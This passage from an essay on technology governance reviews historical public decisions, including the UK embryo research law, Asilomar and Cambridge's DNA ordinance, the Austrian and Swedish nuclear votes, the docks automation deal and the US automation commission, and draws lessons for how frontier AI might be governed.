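The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to a 1979 US government report, but the limit never became American law.

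Parliament nearly chose a ban instead. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and opponents stopped it only by using up the time for debate. Scientists and patients then campaigned for five years. In April 1990, days after researchers announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and laboratories. If Parliament had decided in 1985, it would probably have banned the research.

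The committee's forecasts were mixed. It expected that doctors would be unable to test embryos for genetic disease for "some considerable time", yet they did so within six years. It also discussed cloning by replacing the nucleus of a fertilised egg, which the 1990 Act banned, but the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 used an unfertilised egg. When the High Court ruled in November 2001 that the Act did not cover their method, Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. The committee had admitted that it could not foresee every development, and this was one reason it wanted a permanent authority to keep new techniques under review.

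They paid less attention to the growth of a fertility industry. According to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), the number of IVF patients grew from just over 6,000 in 1991 to over 52,000 in 2023, and patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment. The HFEA can suspend or remove a clinic's licence but cannot fine it. It also has no power over online companies that arrange treatment in other firms' clinics. One such company, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024.

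In 2015 Parliament made another early decision, on mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in that DNA can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can prevent a mother from passing these faults to her child by using healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. British law prohibited this in treatment unless Parliament approved regulations to allow it, so doctors had to wait for a public decision. The HFEA consulted the public in 2012, and expert panels reviewed the safety evidence. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025.

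The 14-day limit is now under pressure. For most of its history it didn't restrict researchers in practice because, as the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* explains, embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for nearly two weeks. Until then, nobody had much to gain by fighting the rule, so its long survival is weaker evidence than it seems that the rule can withstand opposition.

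In 2024 the regulator recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Some opponents reject all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that 70 members of the public deliberated for 15 hours, and most supported some extension or change. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, brought together more than 100 people in 2026 and planned to publish its conclusions that autumn. The limit was still in force on 3 December, according to the council's *Public dialogue*.

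Scientists can also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, but the Act does not cover these structures. The Nuffield Council wants separate rules for them because Australia effectively halted the research by applying its embryo law to it.

Experts disagree about how well the system works today. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, judges that the report has stood the test of time. But in a Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the IVF pioneer Robert Winston said the regulator was no longer fit for purpose and blamed a harsh inspection for driving a leading embryologist out of the field. Ruth Deech, who once chaired the regulator, defended its record but asked Parliament to modernise the law.

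Britain, Germany and the United States had access to the same science but set different rules, which suggests that the British choice had an effect. Germany banned research that destroys embryos in 1990. The US Congress has refused to fund such research since 1996 but has left privately funded work largely to the states.

### Gene splicing at Asilomar and in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did.

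About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the gene-splicing experiments that scientists had paused. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, partly because they doubted that the meeting could agree on anything broader. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided both to impose the pause and to lift it.

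The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US biomedical research, turned the scientists' advice into guidelines in June 1976. Institutions had to follow them to keep their federal grants, but private companies did not.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up the question that same month. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and a local newspaper had reported that the university's own biologists disagreed about it. The city council held two crowded hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account written by radical scientists at the time, reports that the council voted five to four in July for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment. The council also voted to set up a review board.

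The city manager chose the members and, in a letter to the council, rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, fearing that it would set them against each other (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). The eight members included a businessman who sold heating oil, a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher. None worked on recombinant DNA. They questioned scientists from both sides over several months and staged a debate in the style of a trial.

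In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. It went beyond the Asilomar agenda by arguing that even valuable knowledge does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens accept it. In February, after the moratorium had lasted seven months, the Cambridge City Council adopted an ordinance that required laboratories to train all their staff and submit a safety manual to a city committee. The ordinance also applied to work without federal funding and banned experiments in the most dangerous category. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a total ban, voted for it.

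Laypeople therefore understood a new science well enough to set workable conditions for it, though it is less clear that those conditions prevented any harm. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its own guidelines within a few years. Nobody knew in 1976 how small the danger was, and seven months was a modest delay for finding out, although an opponent of local control could reasonably say that Cambridge held up useful research to guard against it.

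The decision also lasted. The council revived the board when companies wanted to use the technique commercially (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). An amended ordinance was still in force in 2022 and set out the membership of the city's biosafety committee (Cambridge Public Health Department, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022). Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, credits the 1976 debate for the biotechnology boom around Kendall Square. That is hard to prove, since companies had good reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT anyway, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry away.

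Neither the scientists nor the city tried to decide what people should do with gene splicing once it was safe in the laboratory. Questions about patents on living things, gene therapy and genetically modified crops came up separately, and Britain later debated the crops at length.

### Nuclear power in Austria and Sweden

Austria's only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was finished and had all its permits when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum in June 1978. Campaigners had turned local worries about safety into a national issue, and the conservative People's Party had withdrawn its support for the plant the year before. The opponents' own history, PLAGE's *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, says the best argument for opening the plant was that the country could not waste so much money.

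Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant on 5 November 1978, by 50.47 per cent to 49.53 per cent on a turnout of 64 per cent. The margin was 29,469 votes, according to the figures in the plant's *The year 1978*, so fewer than 15,000 people could have reversed the result by changing sides. Some of the votes probably had little to do with nuclear power, because Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives another reason to vote no. He stayed, and won a larger majority the following May.

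The referendum was binding, and in December 1978 parliament banned electricity from nuclear fission. Kreisky and his successors still looked for ways to open the plant until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, according to the House of Austrian History. By then the plant's owners had already agreed to liquidate the company. The Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *After the referendum* estimates that the plant cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion. Austrian utilities built a coal-fired power station nearby and burned coal there until 2019, so voters avoided the harms of nuclear power partly by accepting those of coal.

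Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It had six reactors in operation and another six finished or under construction. All three options on the ballot ended in a phase-out. Two allowed all 12 reactors to run until Sweden could do without them, and differed mainly over public ownership and energy saving. They won 18.9 and 39.1 per cent. The third, which would have closed the existing reactors within ten years, won 38.7 per cent. The parties had left out the option of keeping nuclear power indefinitely, so the result doesn't show how many Swedes wanted that. Writing the options gave the parties much the same power as setting the order of votes.

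The vote was advisory. Parliament set 2010 as the final year for nuclear power, but Sweden went on to finish all 12 reactors, which came to supply over 40 per cent of its electricity. The government forced two to close, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and it later removed the remaining limits on their number and location.

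Austria and Sweden had similar politics and heard similar warnings. Austrians could refuse nuclear power by leaving one plant unused, while Swedes would have had to replace a large share of their existing electricity supply. This lock-in explains much of the difference, along with the legal force of the Austrian vote. The Swedish reversal was not necessarily a democratic failure, because concern about climate change had strengthened the case for low-carbon electricity and voters in 1980 had no right to decide for voters in 2010.

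### Machines on the West Coast docks

Longshoremen, as Americans call dockers, still loaded much cargo by hand in the 1950s. On the Pacific coast their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited the weight of each load and fixed the size of work gangs. Some rules required longshoremen to handle the same cargo twice. In some gangs half the men rested while the other half worked. The union's leader, Harry Bridges, came to believe that employers would bring in machines whatever the union did, and that members should give up these rules in exchange for money while employers would still pay.

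The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method required, employers could try their own number while an arbitrator considered the dispute. The union kept the right to object to dangerous work or to an excessive workload for any one man.

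In return, the employers put $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed a minimum weekly income to men who lost hours because of new methods, but not because of a slump. If the money ran short, these payments would shrink in proportion. An illegal strike could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day. The members approved the deal by roughly two to one.

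Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains that only men who were already "fully registered", known as "A" men, could claim the new benefits. They also had first choice of work, ahead of partly registered "B" men and then casual workers. B men had no vote in the union, so the people most likely to lose work had no part in the decision, and neither did the young men who would have become longshoremen ten years later.

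The fund never had to pay the income guarantee, because trade grew and the Vietnam War sent more cargo through the ports. In 1966 the parties divided the unspent $13 million among the A men, who received about $1,200 each. Paul Hartman, an economist who studied the agreement, estimated that employers had saved several times what they paid in. Many longshoremen came to think they had settled for too little. They also had not foreseen how completely the shipping container would change their work by allowing workers far inland to pack the cargo. In 1971 they began a 134-day strike, partly over who would handle containers.

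The dockers' union in New York resisted smaller work gangs until 1964, then accepted them in return for a guaranteed annual income. Containers took over on both coasts. The West Coast agreement therefore had little effect on whether ports mechanized, but it gave longshoremen a share of the gains from the start.

### How the decisions compare

| Decision | Main effects foreseen? | Choice before lock-in? | Binding on builders? | Changed the outcome? | Lasted? |
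|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 1990 Act | Largely for research, much less for the fertility industry | Yes | Yes, by criminal law | Yes | Yes, with amendments |
| Asilomar | Laboratory hazards only | Yes | Only through federal grants | Somewhat, through safer methods | Yes, in a much looser form |
| Cambridge ordinance | Laboratory hazards only | Yes | Yes, within one city | Slightly | Yes, with amendments |
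| Austrian vote | Partly | Too late to save the cost of the plant, but before the country relied on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swedish vote | Partly | No | No | Slightly, through two early closures | No |
| Dock agreement | Job losses yes, the full effect of containers no | Yes | Yes, by contract | Yes for pay and pensions, no for machines | Partly, through later contracts |

The British case counts against a strict reading of the Collingridge dilemma, because Parliament restricted embryo research before it knew most of what scientists would discover. It could do so because it asked a narrow question. MPs could decide how long an embryo could stay in a dish without predicting the future of human reproduction. Cambridge residents likewise judged the safety of particular laboratories, and Austrians decided whether to open one nuclear plant. The question of what AI should do to society is much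 harder to answer, but a public could decide narrower questions separately, such as whether AI may rule on asylum claims.

### Conditions that frontier AI shares and lacks

These decisions were easier because the technology had few builders, needed visible sites and someone's permission, and developed slowly, and because foreign competition was weak. Frontier AI also has few builders, but it only partly meets the conditions of visible sites and permission, and it has neither slow development nor weak foreign competition.

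Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a rule on training could cover nearly all of them, much as the dock agreement covered nearly all the employers on the coast. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy. The firms that use AI are also far too numerous to bargain with one by one.

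Cambridge residents could intervene partly because Harvard's experiments needed a new laboratory. AI companies also need new buildings: enormous data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and usually require planning permission. A town can refuse permission, but the company can often build elsewhere. Compliance is also harder to check. Anyone could see that the Zwentendorf nuclear plant was not running, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving an ordinary one.

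British embryologists need a licence before they start research on embryos, and doctors needed a vote in Parliament before they could offer mitochondrial donation. Governments could require a similar licence for training frontier AI models, since training one takes many thousands of specialised chips. In most countries, however, a company can train a model without anyone's permission. Campaigners who want the public to decide must therefore get a new law passed despite the industry's opposition, whereas opponents of mitochondrial donation only had to persuade Parliament to withhold its approval.

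Embryo research developed slowly enough that Britain could take eight years to get from the start of Warnock's committee to the Act. It took another 26 years before scientists could keep embryos alive for almost as long as the limit allowed. The rise of AI programming that Amodei describes took four years. Cambridge decided in seven months, but a moratorium held back the riskiest experiments while the board worked. Without some way to pace development, a similar board for AI could spend its time on models that companies had already replaced.

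The people who decided could also stop something. Longshoremen could close every major port on the coast, which is why employers paid for their consent. American screenwriters had similar power in 2023, when they struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios may use AI in scripts. Most office workers whose jobs AI may change have no union that could do the same.

Weak foreign competition may have mattered most. Austria could buy electricity from its neighbours, and no country would have gained a military advantage by growing embryos for 20 days. Cargo bound for Los Angeles could not easily go elsewhere, and because the agreement covered the whole coast, no Pacific port could undercut another by ignoring it. So none of these cases tests Dafoe's claim that restraint ends when a stronger rival appears. American and Chinese companies compete directly over frontier AI, and their governments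 expect military benefits from it. That pressure is weaker for many uses of AI within a country. For example, a country that kept human judges in its family courts would lose little to a rival that replaced them with AI.

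## Historical cases in which governments planned the change

Cambridge residents and West Coast longshoremen were responding to other people's plans. A government that designs a large change itself can study the effects and ask the people affected before it happens. Governments have not always done either, and careful planning, consent and good results have often not occurred together. Some of these changes involved no new technology, so for them the test of binding is whether the public's choice bound the people who carried out the change.

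### Soviet collectivisation

In the late 1920s some 25 million peasant households grew most of the Soviet Union's food. Joseph Stalin's government wanted their grain to feed factory workers and pay for imported machinery, but peasants would not sell enough at the low prices it offered. In the winter of 1929–30 the government began forcing them onto collective farms. Officials deported about 1.8 million people in two years as "kulaks", or rich peasants, though many were not rich. Families slaughtered their animals to keep the state from taking them, and by 1933 the country had lost nearly half its cattle. A famine in 1932 and 1933 killed at least 5 million people, mostly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

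James C. Scott, an American political scientist, used Soviet collectivisation in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) to explain how large plans go wrong. Officials can tax and direct only what they can measure, so they favour arrangements that are simple to record. Soviet officials could not easily tell what a family grew on a dozen strips of land, but they could set a quota for one large farm and collect the grain at harvest. The simpler arrangement loses what local people know, such as which field floods in spring, as Hayek's argument about planners' knowledge also predicts. In 1928, for example, three American experts designed an enormous Soviet wheat farm in a Chicago hotel room. Scott thinks such schemes become disasters when leaders have great faith in scientific planning, the state is ready to use force and the population is too weak to resist.

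One criticism is that this account makes the famine look too much like a failure of knowledge. Scott's mechanism explains the poor harvests better than the deaths. Stalin's government received reports of starvation in 1932 but kept exporting grain, and in January 1933 it stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to kill Ukrainians in particular.

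Nikolai Bukharin, a senior Communist, warned that seizing grain would turn the peasants against the state, and Stalin removed him from the party leadership in 1929. Many peasants would not have chosen collective farming. When Stalin briefly let them leave the collective farms in March 1930, after widespread unrest, the share of households in them fell from over half to about a quarter within months. The government then forced the peasants back.

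### Electricity for American farms

In 1935 only about 11 per cent of American farms had mains electricity, although most homes in towns did. Power companies thought running lines to scattered farms was too expensive. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration that May to lend money for the work, and Congress established it by statute a year later. The agency had expected power companies to borrow most of the money, but its main borrowers were cooperatives that farmers formed and owned.

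Neighbours first had to sign up enough households to cover the cost of a line. Each household usually paid $5 to join the cooperative and had one vote in electing its board. The cooperative then borrowed from the government at low interest, built the line and repaid the loan from its members' bills. No farmer had to join. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and nearly 80 per cent by 1950.

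Power companies would have reached some of these farms anyway, so the figures overstate what the loans achieved. In *Flip the Switch* (2015), the economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback followed counties through the 1930s and found that the loans raised crop output and helped prevent a fall in land values, but had much smaller effects outside farming. Borrowers repaid nearly all the money.

The programme avoided the problem Scott describes because the government supplied loans and engineering advice, while farmers decided whether to connect and what to do with the power. It was also an easier case than most because electric light was over 50 years old, and farmers could go to the nearest town to see what it did. As late adopters, they could foresee its effects well, an advantage the first country to use a technology does not have.

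### Sweden's switch to driving on the right

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours in Norway, Denmark and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which made it hard to see oncoming traffic when overtaking. In October 1955 the government asked voters whether to switch sides. About 83 per cent voted against and 15.5 per cent in favour, on a turnout of 53 per cent.

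The referendum was only advisory, and in 1963 parliament decided to switch anyway. The number of cars was rising so fast that every year of delay would make the change more expensive. A national commission spent four years preparing for it. Workers rebuilt junctions and prepared about 360,000 road signs, and bus companies bought vehicles with doors on the other side. The commission advertised the date on milk cartons. At ten to five in the morning on 3 September 1967, the few vehicles still on the roads stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until five o'clock to drive on.

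Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, probably because nervous drivers took more care. By 1969 they were back to about 1,275. The switch therefore brought no obvious lasting gain in safety, but it caused no disaster, and there was no serious movement to reverse it.

Swedish voters had rejected the change directly, but their elected representatives accepted it, so whether Swedes consented depends on which decision counts for more. Those who voted no may have cared more about the trouble of switching than about benefits that would arrive years later. Good preparation made the change go smoothly, but it did not settle whether parliament should have overruled the voters. The planners had an unusually simple task because they could choose the date, state the new rule in a few words and see at once whether everyone was obeying it.

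### The American automation commission

The case closest to present debates about AI began with high unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate reached 7.1 per cent in May 1961, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, and many people blamed machines. Akst (2013) recounts in *Automation Anxiety* that *Life* magazine photographed a new machine tool surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. A group that included the chemist Linus Pauling wanted every family to have an adequate income as a right.

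Senators proposed a commission on automation in July 1963, in one of several bills that appear in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). President Johnson took up the idea the following March. Johnson (1964) warned of "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty" in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*. In August 1964, Congress passed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which first met in January 1965. The commission's report was *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

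Congress had asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change, identify the workers it was likely to displace over the next ten years and find public needs that new technology could meet. Congress also wanted advice on how governments could promote new technology, help workers move to other jobs and share the costs of change.

The president chose the commission's 14 members, and the Senate approved them. They included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them. The members met for two days a month and heard many witnesses, but the commission resembled a negotiation among organised interests more than a discussion among ordinary citizens.

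#### What the commission found

The commission measured the pace of change mainly by output per hour of work, which grew by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, the growth rate rose less, from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2 per cent growth, and in about 24 years, a little over half a working life, at 3 per cent.

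A study of 20 major innovations for the commission found that the average time between a discovery and its first commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. A new product might then need another five years to have a large effect on the economy. The members concluded that most inventions that would matter within a decade were already in commercial development, so sudden change was unlikely. This was a reasonable inference in 1966, but it depends on technologies spreading slowly.

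They also rejected the idea that automation had caused the high unemployment of the 1950s. They argued that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for work. When productivity and the number of workers are both rising, output must grow to keep everyone employed. Output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the members calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. Growth then rose to just over 4.5 per cent a year, helped by a tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell even though machines kept improving.

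But growth would not help everyone equally. The report compares the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front. When demand for goods rises, employers hire people further back, but they reach those with little education and those who face discrimination last. If non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national average.

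The commission did not want to slow technology down. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in the introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement". According to a footnote, the introduction is not part of the official report, but the official chapters take much the same view. In them, the commission argues that a dynamic economy constantly displaces workers and that its benefits justify the displacement. Congress had also asked how to promote technology and help people adjust to it, which left the commission little room to consider controlling the pace of change.

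#### Public jobs and an income floor

The commission wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for the people other employers were least likely to hire. It proposed a five-year programme that would begin with about $2 billion and 500,000 full-time jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and other services. Pay would be at least the federal minimum wage, with a possible exception for young people. The commission estimated that such services could eventually employ 5.3 million relatively low-skilled people.

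It recommended an income floor for those who could not or should not work. Existing welfare payments typically fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, so a low-paid job might leave the family no better off. The members asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government would pay families whose income was below a set level and reduce the payment by only part of what they earned. Cost estimates ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how high the floor was.

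Despite these proposals, the members disagreed about parts of the report. Reuther and other union leaders complained that it lacked urgency, and they wanted national economic planning. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, thought it gave technology too little credit. He also objected to a permanent body of private citizens that would forecast social change and discuss national goals, because he thought that debate should be open to everyone rather than left to a select few.

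The economist Wassily Leontief attacked the commission's diagnosis in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a 1907 commission on the future of horses, which would have seen steady growth in the number of working horses and recommended more spending to keep them all employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of spending could have saved the horses' jobs. Leontief thought machines might likewise weaken the bargaining position of people who live by their labour, while owners of capital prospered. The real commission had treated this as a question of total spending, but Leontief thought the issue was who receives the income. Unlike horses, people can vote, and he expected those in a rich democracy to use politics to get a share. He liked the commission's remedies much better than its reasoning because one of them, an income floor, was a way to provide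 that share.

#### How the pressure disappeared

When Johnson signed the law creating the commission, he said that unemployment was already below 5 per cent and shrinking (quoted in Mitchell 2024). By the time the commission's report came out in February 1966, the rate was 3.8 per cent. The Vietnam War was increasing demand for workers, and politicians had begun to worry about inflation instead. The historian Jerry Prout's *Chasing Automation* (2022) argues that the commission also failed to secure a permanent government body to forecast the effects of technology on jobs, which liberals and trade unions had long wanted.

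The commission had anticipated this and insisted that falling unemployment did not change its recommendations. But fear of automation had been the main reason to act, and in 1966 a politician who wanted to spend $2 billion on public jobs had to explain why they were needed when employers were short of workers.

The income floor lasted longer because it became a way to fix the welfare system, which both conservatives and liberals disliked by the late 1960s, though for different reasons. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. The family could have earned $720 without losing any of the payment, and would then have lost 50 cents for each further dollar earned. A family earning $2,000 would have received $960, and payments would have ended at $3,920 in earnings. Parents whom officials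 considered employable would have had to accept work or training. The plan excluded people without children.

The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, according to Remapping Debate (2013). In the Senate, conservatives feared that it would make more people dependent on the government, while many liberals thought the payments too low. A welfare rights group wanted a base income of $5,500. The last serious attempt failed in 1972, and Nixon formally dropped the plan in 1974.

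Congress created a federal income floor in 1972 for people who were elderly, blind or disabled, and in 1975 it added a tax credit for low-paid working parents. These laws helped people whom Congress did not expect to work and people who already had a job. A healthy adult who had lost a job to a machine could still claim little more than temporary unemployment benefit. Public service jobs returned in the 1970s, when unemployment rose again. The federal government funded about 725,000 of them at the peak in 1978, but Congress ended the programme in the early 1980s.

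The commission correctly forecast that automation would not cause mass unemployment and that less educated workers would suffer most. Akst cites an estimate that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64, after inflation, fell by 28 per cent between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for those who had not finished high school. These figures also reflect trade and a growing number of men without jobs, so automation explains only part of the decline. But the commission was too confident that governments would keep demand high. Its job projections for 1975 assumed 3 per cent unemployment, but after an oil crisis and a deep recession the rate was 8.5 per cent.

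### Trade with China

Chinese exports to the United States faced low tariffs in the 1990s, but only because the president renewed them every year and Congress chose not to overturn the renewals. Without renewal, the average tariff would have risen from about 4 per cent to more than 30. In 2000, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, Congress debated whether to make the low tariffs permanent. The House voted in favour by 237 to 197 and the Senate by 83 to 15.

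President Bill Clinton called the deal "the equivalent of a one-way street", because China would open its markets while the United States merely kept its own open. Trade unions campaigned against it, and the Economic Policy Institute, a union-backed think tank, predicted that it would eliminate more than 800,000 jobs. Members of Congress had therefore heard that jobs would disappear, but hardly anyone expected the losses to be so concentrated in particular towns, or to last so long there.

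The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured these local effects in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided most of the United States into 722 local labour markets and estimated how exposed each was to Chinese imports. A town that made furniture was far more exposed than one that made aircraft. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, so they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity.

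Where imports per worker rose by an extra $1,000 over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The study attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or roughly 1.5 million jobs, to Chinese competition. Few people moved away from the places that lost these jobs. Government payments rose by about $58 per person for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, but only 23 cents of the $58 came from the federal scheme meant for workers who lose their jobs to trade. In a later study, the same economists found that many of these places had not recovered by 2019.

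Comparing towns cannot show what happened to the country as a whole. In 2019, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro used a model of the whole economy to attribute the loss of about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to trade with China. But they also found that employment grew in services and construction, and that Americans were on average about 0.2 per cent better off. Zhi Wang and colleagues argued in 2018 that cheap Chinese parts helped the American firms that used them enough to increase overall employment. These findings challenge the idea that trade with China reduced total employment, but new jobs in another state are little help to a 55-year-old furniture worker.

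Chinese factories were already growing quickly before the vote in 2000, and some of the losses came before it, so the vote was not responsible for all of this. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), found that jobs fell most after 2000 in industries where the threat of higher tariffs had been greatest. The European Union had never made the same threat, and its industries showed no similar pattern. This suggests the vote contributed to the losses by assuring firms that tariffs would stay low, which made them more willing to move production to China.

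Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* estimates that perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs because of Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than employers lay off in a typical month. Yet it argues that these losses helped Donald Trump win the presidency and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s.

### Late shocks and misjudged votes

| Change | Main effects foreseen? | Public choice before lock-in? | Binding on those who carried it out? | Changed the outcome? | Result |
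|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet collectivisation | By some critics | No | No | No | Catastrophe |
| Rural electrification | Largely | Yes, by Congress and each household | Yes, through the loans | Yes, farms got power sooner | Good |
| Sweden's traffic switch | Yes | Yes, but parliament overruled the voters | The referendum no, parliament's decision yes | The referendum at most delayed the switch | Smooth |
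| Automation commission | Displacement yes, the slump of the 1970s no | Advice only | No | Little | Main proposals mostly failed or came later |
| Trade with China | Local losses no | Yes, by Congress | Yes for tariffs, but it placed no duties on firms | Probably | Disputed nationally, bad for many towns |

The automation commission prepared for a shock that did not come when expected, and something similar could happen with AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, compares today's combination of low unemployment and growing fear of automation to the 1960s. If unemployment stays low for several more years, voters may lose interest in plans for job losses shortly before they need them.

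A trigger rule could keep such a plan from lapsing. In 1966 Congress could have passed a law to fund public jobs whenever unemployment rose above 6 per cent. The law would have cost almost nothing at first and would have funded jobs during the recession of 1975. That recession had more to do with oil than with automation, but the commission had pointed out that the exact cause may not matter to someone who has lost a job. The "AI Dividend" described in Semafor's *Debatable* would work similarly, starting payments when certain economic conditions are met.

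A trigger based on national unemployment would have missed the harm from Chinese imports. National unemployment averaged only 4.6 per cent in 2006, when many furniture and textile towns were already in serious trouble. The commission's suggestion to direct its public jobs to regions or groups with high unemployment would have worked better. Even local unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so the share of adults with a job would be a safer measure.

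In 2000 Congress had time to debate, a real choice and the power to carry it out, but it misjudged who would bear the losses. More public discussion might have drawn attention to particular towns, though economists then had few studies of local trade shocks to offer. Congress could also have kept a regular review so that it could respond once the losses appeared. But the law was meant to end the annual review, and Pierce and Schott's findings suggest that the uncertainty this review created had discouraged firms from moving production to China. Keeping the decision open would have protected some workers but reduced the trade that Congress wanted.

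## Measurements across many technologies: how fast they spread, how late laws come and how well effects are forecast

Britain's 62-year wait for an enforceable factory law, and the 43 years between Cincinnati's vote and national car safety standards, may not be typical. Researchers have larger samples of how fast technologies spread and a growing record of AI forecasts, but much less evidence on how late laws come.

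### How long technologies take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries took an average of 45 years to adopt a technology after its invention. They studied 15 technologies, including steel, electricity and computing, in 166 countries over two centuries. Adoption times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around a mean of 47 in their 2008 draft. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 per cent.

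Few countries recorded when they first used a telephone, so the two economists inferred the date from the way use grew. A simple version of this kind of model is:

log of use in year t = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens, growing as much between the first and tenth years of use as between the tenth and the hundredth. A country where telephone use was still climbing steeply in 1920 had probably adopted the telephone recently.

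*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the method to 31 technologies. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. These figures may exaggerate the fall, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years, and the slowest countries may not have adopted it yet. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been shrinking for two centuries, so the trend is older than digital technology.

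American farmers learned about electric light from other people's experience. Shorter lags leave less time for such learning. Most countries got ChatGPT within months of its release.

### First use and reorganised work

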